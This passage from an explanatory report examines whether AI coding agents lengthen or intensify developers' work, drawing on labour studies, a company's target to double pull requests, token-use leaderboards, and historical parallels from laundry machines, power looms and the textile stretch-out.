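Time diaries avoid some of these problems because people account for a whole day. In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) used the American Time Use Survey, in which each respondent records the previous day in 15-minute blocks. Their main sample had 124,385 respondents from 2004 to 2023. The survey doesn't record AI use, so they estimated each occupation's exposure to AI by having a language model compare the occupation's official task descriptions with influential AI patents.

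They then compared occupations at the 25th and 75th percentiles of exposure. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, weekly working time rose by 3.75 hours more in the more exposed occupations than in the less exposed ones. Over the full two decades, the same difference in exposure was associated with 2.25 more hours of work a week. The estimate was about half that when they compared each occupation with itself over time. People in exposed occupations also had less leisure, mainly less time for relaxing, socialising and travel.

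Jiang and colleagues propose three channels through which AI could lengthen the workday:

- **Productivity.** If AI helps a person produce more in an hour, each additional hour is worth more. In the data, both hours and wages rose with exposure.
- **Monitoring.** AI can help employers measure effort, which makes it easier to reward or demand. When remote work spread in 2020, hours rose more in occupations that were more exposed to AI monitoring tools.
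- **Bargaining power.** Workers who share in the gains can afford more leisure. Hours rose most where employers dominated the local job market, or where competition between firms passed the gains on to customers.

The last two channels operate through the employer, so AI could lengthen a developer's day even if the developer never felt tempted to send another prompt.

The main analysis leaves out the technology sector, where many developers work, and the diaries end before agents came into wide use. The 3.75-hour gap also seems too large for ChatGPT use alone to explain. If a quarter of people in the more exposed occupations used it and no one in the less exposed ones did, each user would have had to work an extra 15 hours a week to produce that gap. People who don't use AI could also work longer because of it, for example to keep up with colleagues, or something else may have changed in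 the same occupations in 2023.

Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, scored exposure differently and used later data. According to the review *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), they compared the winter of 2022–23 with that of 2024–25 and found shorter hours in highly exposed US occupations. Those occupations also lost jobs, so the shorter hours may reflect weaker demand for workers more than lighter work. Exposure scores measure only what AI could do in a job, so neither result shows how using AI affects people's hours.

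### Evidence against longer hours

The best causal evidence comes from a randomised trial of an office tool. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 firms for six months. Each firm randomly chose which participants received Microsoft's Copilot in the programs they already used for email, meetings and writing. The study used the same random assignment to estimate the effects on regular users.

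| Hours per week | Average before | Effect of receiving Copilot | Effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Email outside regular hours | 2.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Blocks of 30 minutes or more without email | 26.2 | +1.4 | +4.0 |
| Online meetings | 5.2 | no clear change | no clear change |

Workers who received Copilot spent about 18 minutes less a week on email outside working hours, and regular users spent about 50 minutes less. Workers with Copilot answered about as many email threads as before, and the researchers found no sign that they took on different responsibilities.

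But the trial didn't measure total working time, and reading email faster is different from directing an agent that can build a whole feature. Also, few of the participants' colleagues had Copilot. The cycle that Ranganathan and Ye describe depends on people getting used to faster work around them, which can hardly happen when only one person on a team has the tool. The researchers checked whether the effects were larger where more close colleagues had Copilot. They found no clear difference, but even in that group, only 37% of close colleagues had it on average.

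A much broader survey also found time savings, mostly modest. In March 2026, the U.S. Census Bureau asked workers who had used AI on the job in the past week how many more hours they would have needed without it. In the Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*, 56% said two hours or less and 30% said three or more. Another 10% said AI had saved them no time, and 3% said it had made the work take longer. Coding was not among the five most common uses of AI at work. The Bureau describes some of the savings as a reduced workload, but the answers don't show whether people worked any less.

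In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*) surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark about AI chatbots, including what they did with the time saved. The workers came from 11 occupations, including software development. Among chatbot users, 85% said they put saved time into other job tasks, and about 30% said they spent more time on the tasks the chatbot had sped up. Fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure.

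The researchers linked the survey to government records of hours and earnings, and compared how these changed for chatbot users and non-users after ChatGPT's release. They found no effect on hours and could rule out an average change of more than 2%, which is about 45 minutes in a 37-hour week. The result held for people who used chatbots daily and for those who reported large productivity gains. None of the 11 occupations showed a significant effect, though the estimate for developers alone will be less precise than the average across all 11.

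This is the strongest evidence against a general rise in hours, but the records end in December 2024, before most developers had agents. They also come from the tax authorities, so they may not include a salaried developer's unpaid evening of prompting, which is the kind of work the Berkeley researchers described.

Entirely new tasks were less common in Denmark than the Berkeley account might suggest. About 8% of users reported them at workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, and about 17% at those that did. Many of these tasks came from the technology itself, such as reviewing AI output or fitting chatbots into existing systems. Software developers mentioned fine-tuning coding assistants. Among people who had never used a chatbot, 4% also reported new work because of chatbots. Part of the difference between workplaces may have other causes, because, as *From Exposure to Adoption*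 (2026) points out, firms that adopt AI are often reorganising work in other ways too. Their employees might have taken on new tasks anyway.

Most of the Danish users, then, spent the time they saved on other work, and their weeks stayed about the same length. This doesn't necessarily mean their work intensified, since an hour spent helping a colleague may be no more demanding than the hour of drafting it replaced. At the company the Berkeley researchers studied, by contrast, people filled the pauses in their day and kept several tasks going at once, which could make a week more tiring without making it longer.

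## Do employers expect more output once agents arrive?

Some employers do. Since 2025, several technology companies have required engineers to use AI, judged them partly by how much they use it, or set higher targets for finished work. It is unclear how common this is, because no large 2026 survey seems to have asked developers whether their managers raised their targets. The most detailed evidence comes from the company mentioned earlier that told its developers to double their output. They did so in ten months without working many more hours, but colleagues commented on a much smaller share of their code changes.

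### A target of twice the output

The company sells customer-support software and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer emailed them a goal of using AI to double engineering productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for AI coding tools, first mainly Cursor and then Claude Code, and put no limit on their use.

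*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* covers 802 developers there and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

AI doesn't account for all of that rise. Early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues before they started using AI, so comparing users with non-users wouldn't isolate its effect. The researchers instead compared the months after each developer began using AI with the months before. They then adjusted for changes over the same period among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same, since a product launch or a holiday would affect everyone.

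Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after starting to use AI, an increase of 1.5 times. Over the same months, colleagues whose AI use didn't change go from 20 to 24, an increase of 1.2 times. The estimated effect of AI is to multiply output by 1.5 ÷ 1.2, or 1.25.

On this kind of comparison, the researchers cautiously estimate that AI had raised output by 46% as of April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain came gradually as they used it more. The gradual part is less certain because the researchers measured use by counting AI-written lines, which developers who produce more will accumulate faster anyway. When the researchers averaged over all the months after adoption, the gain ranged from 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method, and under one of the strictest methods it could have been due to chance.

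The method also assumes that, without AI, adopters' output would have followed the same trend as their colleagues' output. Adopters' output was flat in the months before they started using AI, which supports this assumption. But if someone started using AI and decided to work harder in the same month, the comparison would attribute the effects of both to AI.

The 1.46 figure also doesn't measure the target's effect, because the comparison deliberately removes anything that affected the whole company in a given month, including pressure from the target. Output across the company rose only about 10% at the time of the announcement, but any pressure that built up as the deadline approached would be hard to separate from the effect of better models. The target may have mattered mostly by getting developers to start using Claude Code, since most did so in the months after it.

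Developers can inflate their pull request count by splitting work into smaller pieces, but the researchers found that pull requests got larger. The median grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Developers also didn't pad the count with chores such as updating dependencies. Compared with their own earlier work, they produced about 2.1 times as many new features and 2.6 times as many bug fixes, while maintenance rose to 1.9 times its earlier number. However, AI may write longer code, and some of the extra fixes may repair faults it introduced, so it isn't clear how much more useful the company's software became.

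The gain was also uneven, although everyone had the same target. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. A developer who maintained the product's old core may have been asked to double their output with a tool that barely sped them up.

Working time changed much less than output:

| Average per developer | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
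|---|---|---|
| Pull requests a month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines changed a month | 5,246 | 12,505 |
| Active days a month | 14.1 | 15.2 |
| Active weekend days a month | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Hours from first to last recorded activity in a day | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Share of activity off-hours | 7% | 11% |

"Off-hours" here means more than five hours away from the time of day when that developer usually worked in 2024.

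### What happened to code review

The number of pull requests at the company rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Human approvals without a written comment stayed at about half of all pull requests. AI reviewers made up for much of the drop in human review, as their coverage rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

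Because the total number of pull requests tripled, the number with a written human comment still rose by roughly two-thirds. The number of reviewers grew by half, so the average per reviewer rose by only about a tenth. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have been able to read only a fairly fixed amount of code carefully, and most of the extra code went through without a careful read.

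Changes that received a written review took longer to merge. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of these pull requests took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered mainly because more changes skipped written review.

Despite the thinner review, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) stayed flat or fell slightly. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because reverts would probably have risen if reviewers had started approving badly broken code. Developers were more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week of merging their AI-written changes, but their likelihood of opening a new feature rose almost as much, so they seem to have been busier in general.

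A flat revert rate is weaker evidence that the code was good. Someone has to notice a fault before reverting the change that caused it, and fewer people were reading the code. Developers can also fix a fault with another change instead of a revert. Code that works but is hard to maintain doesn't affect the rate, and most of the AI-written code was less than a year old when the data ended. Reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level, though more slowly than pull requests as a whole.

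The data also fit a more optimistic explanation, that much of the lost human review may have rarely caught serious faults, or that the AI reviewers may have caught them just as well. To find out, the company would need records of defects and outages, which the researchers didn't have.

### Rules and rankings at other companies

Shopify, which makes software for online shops, set an early example. In spring 2025 its chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told staff that using AI well was "a fundamental expectation of everyone at Shopify", according to Fortune (2025). The company added questions about AI use to its performance reviews. Teams that wanted more staff first had to show why AI couldn't do the work. That last rule probably affects workload most, because an overloaded team that would once have asked for another colleague now has to try to absorb the work with AI first.

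The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase gave engineers a week to start using AI coding tools, and its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, fired some who missed the deadline without a good reason. Shibu (2025) reports in *Coinbase’s CEO Fired Software Engineers Who Didn’t Adopt AI Tools* that the company also wanted AI to generate half of its new code by the end of September 2025, up from a third. In May 2026 it cut 14% of its staff. Armstrong partly blamed a downturn in the crypto market, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes in *Coinbase didn’t just lay off 14% of its staff due to AI* that some companies use AI as a flattering excuse for layoffs. Alongside the cuts, Coinbase planned teams that could consist of one person directing agents, with the combined duties of an engineer, a designer and a product manager.

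Other companies have measured how much AI their engineers use, usually in tokens, the units of text that AI models process and providers bill for. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it would be alarming if an engineer earning $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens, according to The Decoder. Gergely reports in *The Pulse* that an engineer at Salesforce described a desktop widget that showed each person's spending next to a minimum, which was recently $100 on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor. A Meta employee built a leaderboard that ranked more than 85,000 colleagues by tokens used.

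Engineers can meet a token target without producing anything, but doing so still takes time. A Microsoft engineer admitted to Gergely that they had asked AI questions the documentation already answered, prototyped features they had no intention of building, and used the agent for jobs that would have been much faster by hand. The engineer was new to the company and afraid of appearing to use too little AI. Formal reassurance may not remove that fear. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon told employees token use wouldn't count in performance reviews, but several still worried that managers were watching it.

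By the second half of 2026, many companies had turned against the practice. LeadDev's *The tokenmaxxing hype didn’t last long* (2026) describes how Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Uber dropped or retreated from their leaderboards. In the survey it cites, 58% of respondents said their organisation measured AI's impact by token use, and 57% thought this measure failed to capture AI's real value. The 57% are probably right, since Agarwal and colleagues found that when an engineer's spending doubled, their commits rose by only about 10%. In October, Amazon told engineers in new guidelines to stop treating token use as proof of productivity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*.

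Developers may find their targets more demanding if employers start setting them for output instead of token use. Wu, the head of Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin and so has an interest in the matter, told Fortune (2026) that companies should rank engineers by what they produce instead of by tokens. Output is more sensible to measure, but an engineer can use up tokens by leaving an agent running overnight, while every additional pull request needs someone to specify it and, ideally, someone to check it.

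### How common are higher targets?

LeadDev's survey of 600 engineering leaders comes closest to a direct answer. When asked how AI was most affecting their approach to engineering talent, 18% chose higher productivity expectations for their teams, while 49% chose training existing engineers to work with AI. Leaders were choosing the main effect, so some who chose training may also have raised expectations, and the true share that did so is probably higher than 18%.

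Developers report more pressure than that figure suggests. In a HackerRank report described by CIO Dive, more than two-thirds said the pressure to deliver projects faster had grown. Layoffs or tighter budgets could also contribute to that pressure, and developers may feel it even if nobody has changed a formal target.

High expectations can also prevent the gains that employers want. Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Maybe We Need Some More Examples*, interviewed 54 developers at a large software company that was promoting AI heavily. They chose the developers in pairs from the same team, pairing someone who used GitHub Copilot often with someone who seldom did. Many participants said management expected more from them because they had the tools. One expected that "the bar is gonna be raised every year", whether or not the tools had made people faster.

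It takes time to learn which tasks suit AI and how to describe them. Developers with tight deadlines said they had little time to experiment, so they went back to methods they already knew. They then worked at their old pace under the new expectations, which left even less time to learn. The researchers call this the productivity pressure paradox.

The interviews can't show how often this happens. It isn't inevitable, because one developer in every pair had become a frequent user on the same team and under the same manager. One of these frequent users had set aside a whole day to try the tool. Still, the figures from the company with the doubling target suggest that the gains come slowly. On a less cautious estimate than the 1.46 above, developers' output was about 1.5 times its old level three months after they started using AI and about twice its old level after nine months, though the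 models also improved in the meantime. If a manager had demanded a doubling within one quarter, most developers couldn't have achieved it through AI alone and would have had to work longer or check less.

### Why faster workers get higher targets

Employers often can't see how long a job really takes, so they judge by what workers have produced before. If someone beats their target easily, the employer learns that the target was too low and raises it. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and a classic example is Soviet planning, where a factory that exceeded its quota could expect a larger one the next year. A simple version is:

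next target = current target + k × (output − current target)

The variable k is the share of any output above target that the employer adds to the next target, from 0 to 1. Suppose a developer's target is 20 pull requests a month, k is 0.8, and an agent lets them finish 30 in the same hours. If they hand in all 30, they get praise once, but their next target is 28. If they hand in only 21, their next target is 20.8 and they can keep most of the saved time, so they have a reason to hide how much faster they have become.

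Hiding it is difficult because agents and code repositories record so much. According to the same engineer, anyone at Salesforce could look up a colleague's token spending. Comparison with colleagues also makes hiding it harder, because a developer who submits 21 pull requests looks slow once a teammate has submitted 30. One frequent user whom Miller and colleagues interviewed wanted to be among the productive people to avoid being "left behind". When teammates think this way, the normal pace can rise even if their manager never mentions a target.

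There is little direct evidence, though, that employers raise developers' targets after output rises. The doubling target doesn't quite qualify, because the company set it before most of the gain had appeared. A better test would be whether the company raised the target again once developers had met it, but the data end in the month they met it.

Employers may also want more code because it costs less to produce. In the first section's example, a 60% rise in tasks used up all the time the agent saved. In general, total work rises if the lower cost increases demand by more than enough to use up the time saved, and falls if demand grows by less than that. William Stanley Jevons made the same argument about coal in 1865, when more efficient steam engines were increasing Britain's coal use.

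Demand for software seems likely to rise as it becomes easier to produce, at least for now, because most companies have a long list of features they want but haven't built. In the LeadDev survey, 71% of leaders said their teams were prioritising new features for the next year, and 48% said the same of maintenance and old, badly structured code. At the company with the doubling target, total pull requests tripled while output per developer doubled, which implies that the number of people contributing code grew by about half. The company found work for both the faster developers and the additional contributors, some of whom may have been managers returning to programming.

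Spending on Claude Code there rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request. That is still small compared with a developer's salary, but large companies have begun to cap their employees' AI use to control costs, according to The Information's *Cognition’s Plan to Limit Tokenmaxxing to the Most Efficient Engineers*. A cap would also limit how much more output an employer could expect from each person.

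An employer could meet higher demand for code by hiring more people instead of giving each developer more work. But rules like Shopify's make hiring harder, and cuts like Coinbase's leave fewer people to share the work, so more of the extra demand falls on the existing staff and their agents.

Developers can keep the time they save in some circumstances. A freelancer who has agreed a fixed price for a website can finish on Wednesday and take the rest of the week off, at least until clients learn how quick the work has become and offer less. A salaried developer can do something similar if their output is hard to count or they maintain a stable product with few requests. Employers who worry about losing people may also let developers keep some of the time. But these cases may not be typical, since few of the Danish chatbot users described earlier took their saved time as breaks or leisure.

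### More output in nearly the same hours

An employer could reply that none of this makes the workload heavier, because developers who merge twice as many pull requests in nearly the same hours have become more productive. Someone who swaps a shovel for a mechanical digger also moves far more earth without working harder.

The claim about hours mostly holds at the company with the doubling target. Active days rose by 8%, and the daily gap between first and last recorded activity rose by about 19%. Together, these increases suggest at most 28% more hours a month, compared with 109% more pull requests. The true increase in hours is probably far smaller, since extra commits tend to lengthen the recorded day even for people who work the same hours. The researchers estimate that extra working days explain at most a fifth of the rise in output. Weekend work doubled, but only from about one day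 every three and a half months to one every seven weeks.

The study did not measure effort or how developers felt, so it can't show whether each hour became more demanding. The amount of code gives a rough idea. The average developer's changes came to about 370 lines per active day in early 2025 and about 820 in April 2026. Developers had written much of the early 2025 code themselves, so they knew what was in it. To know the newer code equally well, they would have to read more than twice as many lines a day. That might still be easier than writing 370 by hand, in which case the employer is right. Or they might read only part of the code and leave more of the checking to other people and AI, which would keep their own load down.

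The digger comparison works less well for reviewers, because each additional pull request gives them more to read. Reviewers at this company commented on a smaller share of changes than before, which is partly why the company could double its output without much longer hours. If they had kept commenting on the same share, each would have had to comment on about twice as many changes.

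## Did earlier labour-saving technology lighten work?

Earlier machines usually made tasks quicker and often less exhausting, but they seldom shortened the working week by themselves. People mostly used the saved time to do more of the same work, or to take over work that other people used to do. Working hours fell a long way after the nineteenth century, in large part because of strikes, economic slumps and laws.

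### Ten times as much laundry

Housework is a useful case because no employer sets the targets. *Less Work For Mother?*, an article by historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan in *Invention & Technology*, describes how washing machines, vacuum cleaners, refrigerators and modern stoves spread through American homes between 1920 and 1960. Full-time housewives worked 50 to 60 hours a week in the first time studies, early in the twentieth century, and still did decades later, when they had these machines. The early samples were small, and researchers disagreed about whether an hour at the playground counted as work, so the studies could have missed a change of a few hours.

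Washing machines replaced the washboard, but laundry took an average of 6.2 hours a week in 1964, up from 5.8 in 1925, because households were washing more. Men gave up detachable collars and cuffs, so the whole shirt now needed washing. People changed two sheets a week instead of one, and teenagers put on clean underwear every day instead of every weekend. By the 1980s the average housewife was washing about ten times as much, by weight, as her mother had. In the first section's identity, the number of tasks had grown about as fast as the time per task had shrunk.

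Machines also led housewives to take on work that other people had been paid to do. Many families, including some very poor ones, had paid a laundress or used a commercial laundry. Once they owned a washing machine, it seemed wasteful to keep paying, so the housewife did the laundry herself. The vacuum cleaner arrived as servants were becoming scarcer, falling from one for about every 11 households in 1910 to one for every 17 in 1920. In richer homes, the housewife often vacuumed floors that a maid had once swept. Similarly, employees at the company in the Berkeley field study used AI for work they would once have outsourced.

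The car also shifted work onto households. Grocers, bakers and doctors used to come to the house, but they stopped as more of their customers learned to drive. By 1974 women spent about one working day a week on the road and in shops, compared with less than two hours in the 1920s. Shops saved money on delivery because their customers spent time collecting the goods. Similarly, when a developer saves hours by using an agent, a reviewer may have to spend those hours instead.

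Cowan credits the machines with removing much of the physical drudgery of housework. This made it feasible to hold a paid job and still run a household, though women who did both had about 35 hours of housework a week on top of the job. Some early machines didn't save effort. One home economist measured a student's metabolism and found that cleaning a carpet with a vacuum cleaner took more energy than using a stiff broom, although it got the carpet cleaner.

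Whether housework stayed constant depends on which women researchers count. Joann Vanek's *Time Spent in Housework* (Scientific American, 1974) made the claim famous. It found that women without paid jobs spent as much time on housework as women had 50 years earlier, while women with jobs spent less. The average can therefore fall as more women take jobs, even if neither group changes its habits. The share of American wives in the labour force rose from about 25% in 1950 to 50% in 1980. If women without jobs did 55 hours of housework a week and women with jobs did 35, that rise would have cut the average from 50 hours to 45.

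The economist Valerie Ramey later combined many early studies of particular groups into estimates for the whole population, which NBER's *Trends in Time Use in Twentieth Century America* summarises. On these estimates, women's housework fell over the century, especially after 1965, but men's rose, and the average per person ended slightly higher than it began. The relief for women came much later than the machines' advertisers promised, and partly because other people took on some of the work.

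Some of the freed time went to children. Gershuny (1997) reported in *Time for the family* that mothers with full-time jobs spent more time on childcare in 1995 than mothers without jobs had in 1961. Many of them probably preferred childcare to scrubbing sheets. If so, their weeks got better even where the hours didn't fall.

### One weaver, many looms

Cotton weaving is the closest precedent for supervising several agents at once. In 1802 an American weaver worked one handloom. By 1902 a weaver minded seven or eight power looms and produced over 25 times as much cloth an hour (Bessen, 2008, *More Machines or Better Machines?*).

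A power loom ran by itself until a thread broke or the yarn ran out, and then the weaver had to fix the problem and restart it. With too few looms, the weaver stood waiting for one to stop. With too many, stopped looms waited for the weaver. If the stops come at regular intervals, the number of looms that keeps everything busy is:

looms per weaver = (running time between stops + time to fix a stop) ÷ time to fix a stop

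If a loom runs for five minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one weaver can tend six looms. That number makes full use of both the looms and the weaver, but it leaves the weaver no pauses. In practice, threads broke at random, so several looms could stop at once. Bessen's simulations show that each extra loom then adds less output.

The same calculation applies to agents. If an agent runs for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, a developer can keep five going. If it finishes in one minute and needs two minutes of checking, the limit is one and a half. This may partly explain why most of the METR staff described earlier averaged little more than one main agent at a time.

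Weavers came to run more looms each, partly because looms needed less attention than before. For example, a device called the weft fork stopped the loom when the yarn broke or ran out. Without it, the loom kept running with no yarn, and the weaver had to wind the loom back, sometimes by hundreds of passes of the shuttle.

Weavers in the mills of Lowell, Massachusetts, took on more looms in the mid-nineteenth century without any major new invention. During a depression in 1842, the owners gave each weaver three looms instead of two. The weavers couldn't keep up, so the owners slowed the looms by about 15%. After about a year and a half, the looms were back at their old speed, and each loom produced nearly as much cloth as before.

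Some historians have treated this as plain exploitation, with owners making weavers work harder, but Bessen thinks the weavers mostly got better at the job. The mills paid by the piece and didn't cut the rate until August 1842, so if effort explained the output, weavers should have produced the most in June and July, when each piece earned them the most. Their output showed no clear trend until it rose in early 1844, which fits the time new weavers needed to learn. A later version of the paper, Bessen's *More Machines, Better Machines…or Better Workers?* (2012), describes the improvement as better workers spending less time monitoring the looms.

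That is good evidence that weavers needed new skills to manage a third loom, but weaker evidence that the job got no harder, because payroll records show how much cloth weavers produced, not how tired they were. Bessen accepts that weavers with three looms may well have put in more effort too.

The weavers kept little of the gain. The owners eventually cut the piece rate by 28%, so a weaver running 50% more looms at full speed made 50% more cloth but earned only about 8% more. While the looms were still slow, the new rate would have left the same weaver earning about 8% less than before. From 1835 to 1855, output per weaver-hour at one Lowell mill rose by about 80% and hourly pay by less than 10%. Customers probably got part of the difference, since cloth had become much cheaper relative to wages.

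The owners accepted a loss of roughly 15% of a year's output per loom while the weavers learned. According to Bessen (2003), in *Technology and Learning by Factory Workers*, the change would have been unprofitable before 1842, and it coincided with a shift towards hiring local people, who stayed longer. Many of the developers Miller and colleagues interviewed had no such allowance for learning and had to learn to use AI under their existing deadlines.

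### The stretch-out

Mill owners in the American South went much further in the 1920s, in what workers called the stretch-out. According to South Carolina Encyclopedia's *Stretch-out*, efficiency experts arrived at Saxon Mills in South Carolina in 1927 and tripled the load of Charles Putnam, a veteran weaver who had been tending 26 looms. Macmillan's history textbook *Seeking the American Promise* gives a similar increase for the industry, from 30 looms per worker in 1920 to 90 or more by 1929.

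There was an engineering case for giving each weaver more looms. Frances Perkins, the US labour secretary during the 1934 textile strike, explained in an oral history held by Columbia University that better machinery and humidifiers had made threads break much less often. If a loom runs twice as long between stops, a weaver can mind nearly twice as many looms without working harder. The mills also moved simpler parts of the weaver's job to lower-paid helpers.

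But the managers at Saxon Mills changed much more than the number of looms. They timed workers with stopwatches, even on trips to the toilet. They abolished scheduled meal breaks, lengthened the day without extra pay, and fined weavers for faults that the weavers blamed on looms running too fast. By 1930 these fines had cut Putnam's wages substantially.

A trade journal of the time described a gentler version at another southern mill, and Textile World's *The Country And The Industry Pull Out Of The Depression* retells the account. A superintendent asked a weaver with 24 looms to try 60. That was too many, so they settled on 55 and agreed that the weaver would get half of the savings. Other weavers then asked for more looms too. The journal was hostile to unions, which gave it a strong motive to pick a favourable example. Even so, the mill ended up running a thousand looms with less than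 half as many weavers, so the raises were funded by the wages of people who no longer worked there.

Strikes spread through South Carolina's mills in 1929 and often won lighter loads. A state legislative committee agreed that the mills were putting "more work on the employees than they can do", but the legislature took no further action. In 1934 workers held a much larger strike for set limits on workloads and a 30-hour week at the same pay, but it failed. The federal board that investigated recommended no basic change in rules or wages, according to Encyclopedia of Alabama's *General Textile Strike of 1934*.

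British unions were better able to resist increases in looms per weaver, and Bessen cites a contemporary view that mills there ran their looms faster instead. A limit on one part of the workload can lead employers to raise another. For instance, a cap on agents per developer wouldn't stop a manager from shortening deadlines.

### Computers and the pace of office work

Much of the research on how computers affect effort comes from Britain. Researchers can't measure effort as directly as hours, so they ask workers about it. In the British skills surveys, workers rate how strongly they agree that "My job requires that I work very hard" and report how often their job involves very high speed or tight deadlines. People may differ in what they mean by "very hard", but if the wording stays the same, a shift across thousands of answers probably reflects a real change.

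Between 1992 and 1997, the share of workers who strongly agreed that their job required very hard work rose from 32% to 38% in the private sector and from 32% to 44% in the public sector (Green 2002, *Why Has Work Effort Become More Intense?*). Shorter hours didn't make up for this, because average hours per worker had stopped falling at the start of the 1980s (Green, *It's been a hard day's night*). Effort then levelled off for some years before rising again after 2006 (Felstead, Gallie and colleagues, *Work Intensification in Britain*). By 2017, 31% of workers had to work at very high speed most or all of the time, up four percentage points in five years (Green, Felstead and colleagues, *Work Intensity in Britain*).

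Green's explanation is effort-biased technological change, his term for technology that raises the output of people who work hard more than that of people who don't. In a call centre, software delivers the next call as soon as the last one ends. Someone willing to answer calls without a break gets through many more than before, while someone who pauses between them gains little. Employers then have more reason to want the first kind of worker, and they can use the same software to identify them. In one Japanese factory, workstations had lights that were green when the worker had time to spare, amber when the worker was close to the limit, and red to stop the line, and managers preferred them to be amber.

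Coding agents seem to fit this description. A developer who starts another task whenever an agent is busy can produce much more than one who waits for it to finish. Laptops and mobile phones already let people do useful work on trains and at home, and an agent makes a spare five minutes there more productive.

In *The Autonomy Paradox* (2013), Mazmanian, Orlikowski and Yates described professionals who felt freer because mobile email let them answer messages from anywhere. As more of them did so, colleagues came to expect replies at all hours, and switching off became harder for everyone. Like the cycle the Berkeley researchers describe, this could happen without a manager ordering it.

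It's harder to say how much of the rise in effort comes from technology. Green (2002) used a 1998 survey in which managers described changes at their own workplaces. Technological change was a prime cause, reinforced by policies that tied pay to effort. The decline of unions and the growing use of temporary workers had comparatively modest effects. But Green counts new ways of organising work as technological change, including some that managers could introduce without new computers, so the result doesn't separate the effects of technology from those of management. Managers may also have been more willing to mention new equipment than their own pressure on staff.

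*Working Still Harder* (Green, Felstead and colleagues, 2022) covers the period from 2001 to 2017. Because each survey interviewed different people, the study followed groups defined by occupation and industry instead of individuals, and tested whether effort rose most in the groups where working conditions changed most. This keeps permanent differences between jobs, such as nursing always being more hectic than archiving, from affecting the result.

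Their model accounted for 51% of the rise in work intensity, but that figure combines technology with changes in how employers organised work, a growing need to learn new things, and the spread of self-employment. The other 49% is unexplained. The researchers interpret the whole pattern in terms of the balance of power between workers and employers, which is plausible but harder to test. The timing also suggests that computers alone weren't responsible, since effort levelled off in the late 1990s and early 2000s, while the internet was spreading through offices.

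Time diaries support the surveys, and they don't depend on what people mean by "hard". *Work Effort in the UK* (2022) compared British diaries over four decades and found that people had come to take less leisure at work, such as breaks and chats. The drop was largest in routine jobs, and offshoring or competition for jobs couldn't explain it, so the paper attributes it to technology that changes routine work. Developers' jobs have been much less routine than most, so the finding may not carry over.

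### Two outcomes in radiology

Digital imaging made radiologists' work heavier in at least one respect. Faster scanners produced many more images per patient, and doctors ordered more scans. Software made it easier to scroll through the images, but radiologists still had to look at them. At the Mayo Clinic in the United States, each radiologist had about three CT and MRI images to read per minute of the working day in 1999 and about 16 in 2010.

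In Swedish breast screening, by contrast, AI cut the reading work. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there. In MASAI, a randomised trial of more than 80,000 women, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk, and most then went to one radiologist instead of two. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found at least as many cancers. The screening programme decides which women to invite and how often, so quicker reading couldn't lead to more scans.

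Even here, the saving was in readings, not hours at work. A hospital short of radiologists will probably give them other work in the time saved. But the trial's rules removed one of the two readings from most cases, whereas a tool that only made each reading faster would have left every scan with two readers.

### How the working week became shorter

American labour productivity rose eightfold during the twentieth century, as Ramey notes in the NBER summary. If people had taken all of that gain as time off, a 60-hour week would have shrunk to seven and a half hours. John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that his grandchildren's generation might work 15 hours a week, and Freeman, in *Why Do We Work More than Keynes Expected?*, asks why that didn't happen. Full-time weeks in rich countries did fall, from around 60 hours in the late nineteenth century to about 40, but people took most of the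 productivity gain as higher income.

More productive machines made a shorter working week possible in the American textile industry, but it took a depression and legislation to bring it about. Looms had been getting more productive for over a century, yet the mills ran ten- and twelve-hour days. In 1933, with mass unemployment, the industry's own institute recommended a 40-hour week to share out the jobs. A federal law of 1938 then phased in a 40-hour limit, with time-and-a-half pay beyond it.

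That law helps developers less, because it now exempts many well-paid computer professionals from overtime pay. Employers can let these workers' hours grow without paying them more.

Shorter hours also don't guarantee lighter work. Green and colleagues point out that when France began introducing a 35-hour week in 2000, many employers made each hour of work more intense to compensate. A fall in average working hours doesn't always mean more leisure, either. In the United States, extra years of schooling offset most of the century's decline in hours worked per person.

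### What separated lighter work from heavier work

| Case | What took less time or attention | What grew | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home laundry | Washing each item | Amount washed, and washing once sent out | Households |
| Lowell mills, 1842 | Minding each loom, once weavers had learned | Looms per weaver | Mill owners |
| Southern mills, 1920s | Mending broken threads | Looms per weaver, and pace | Owners and efficiency experts |
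| Call centres | Waiting between calls | Calls per hour | Managers |
| Swedish breast screening | Second readings | Nothing within the trial | The screening programme |

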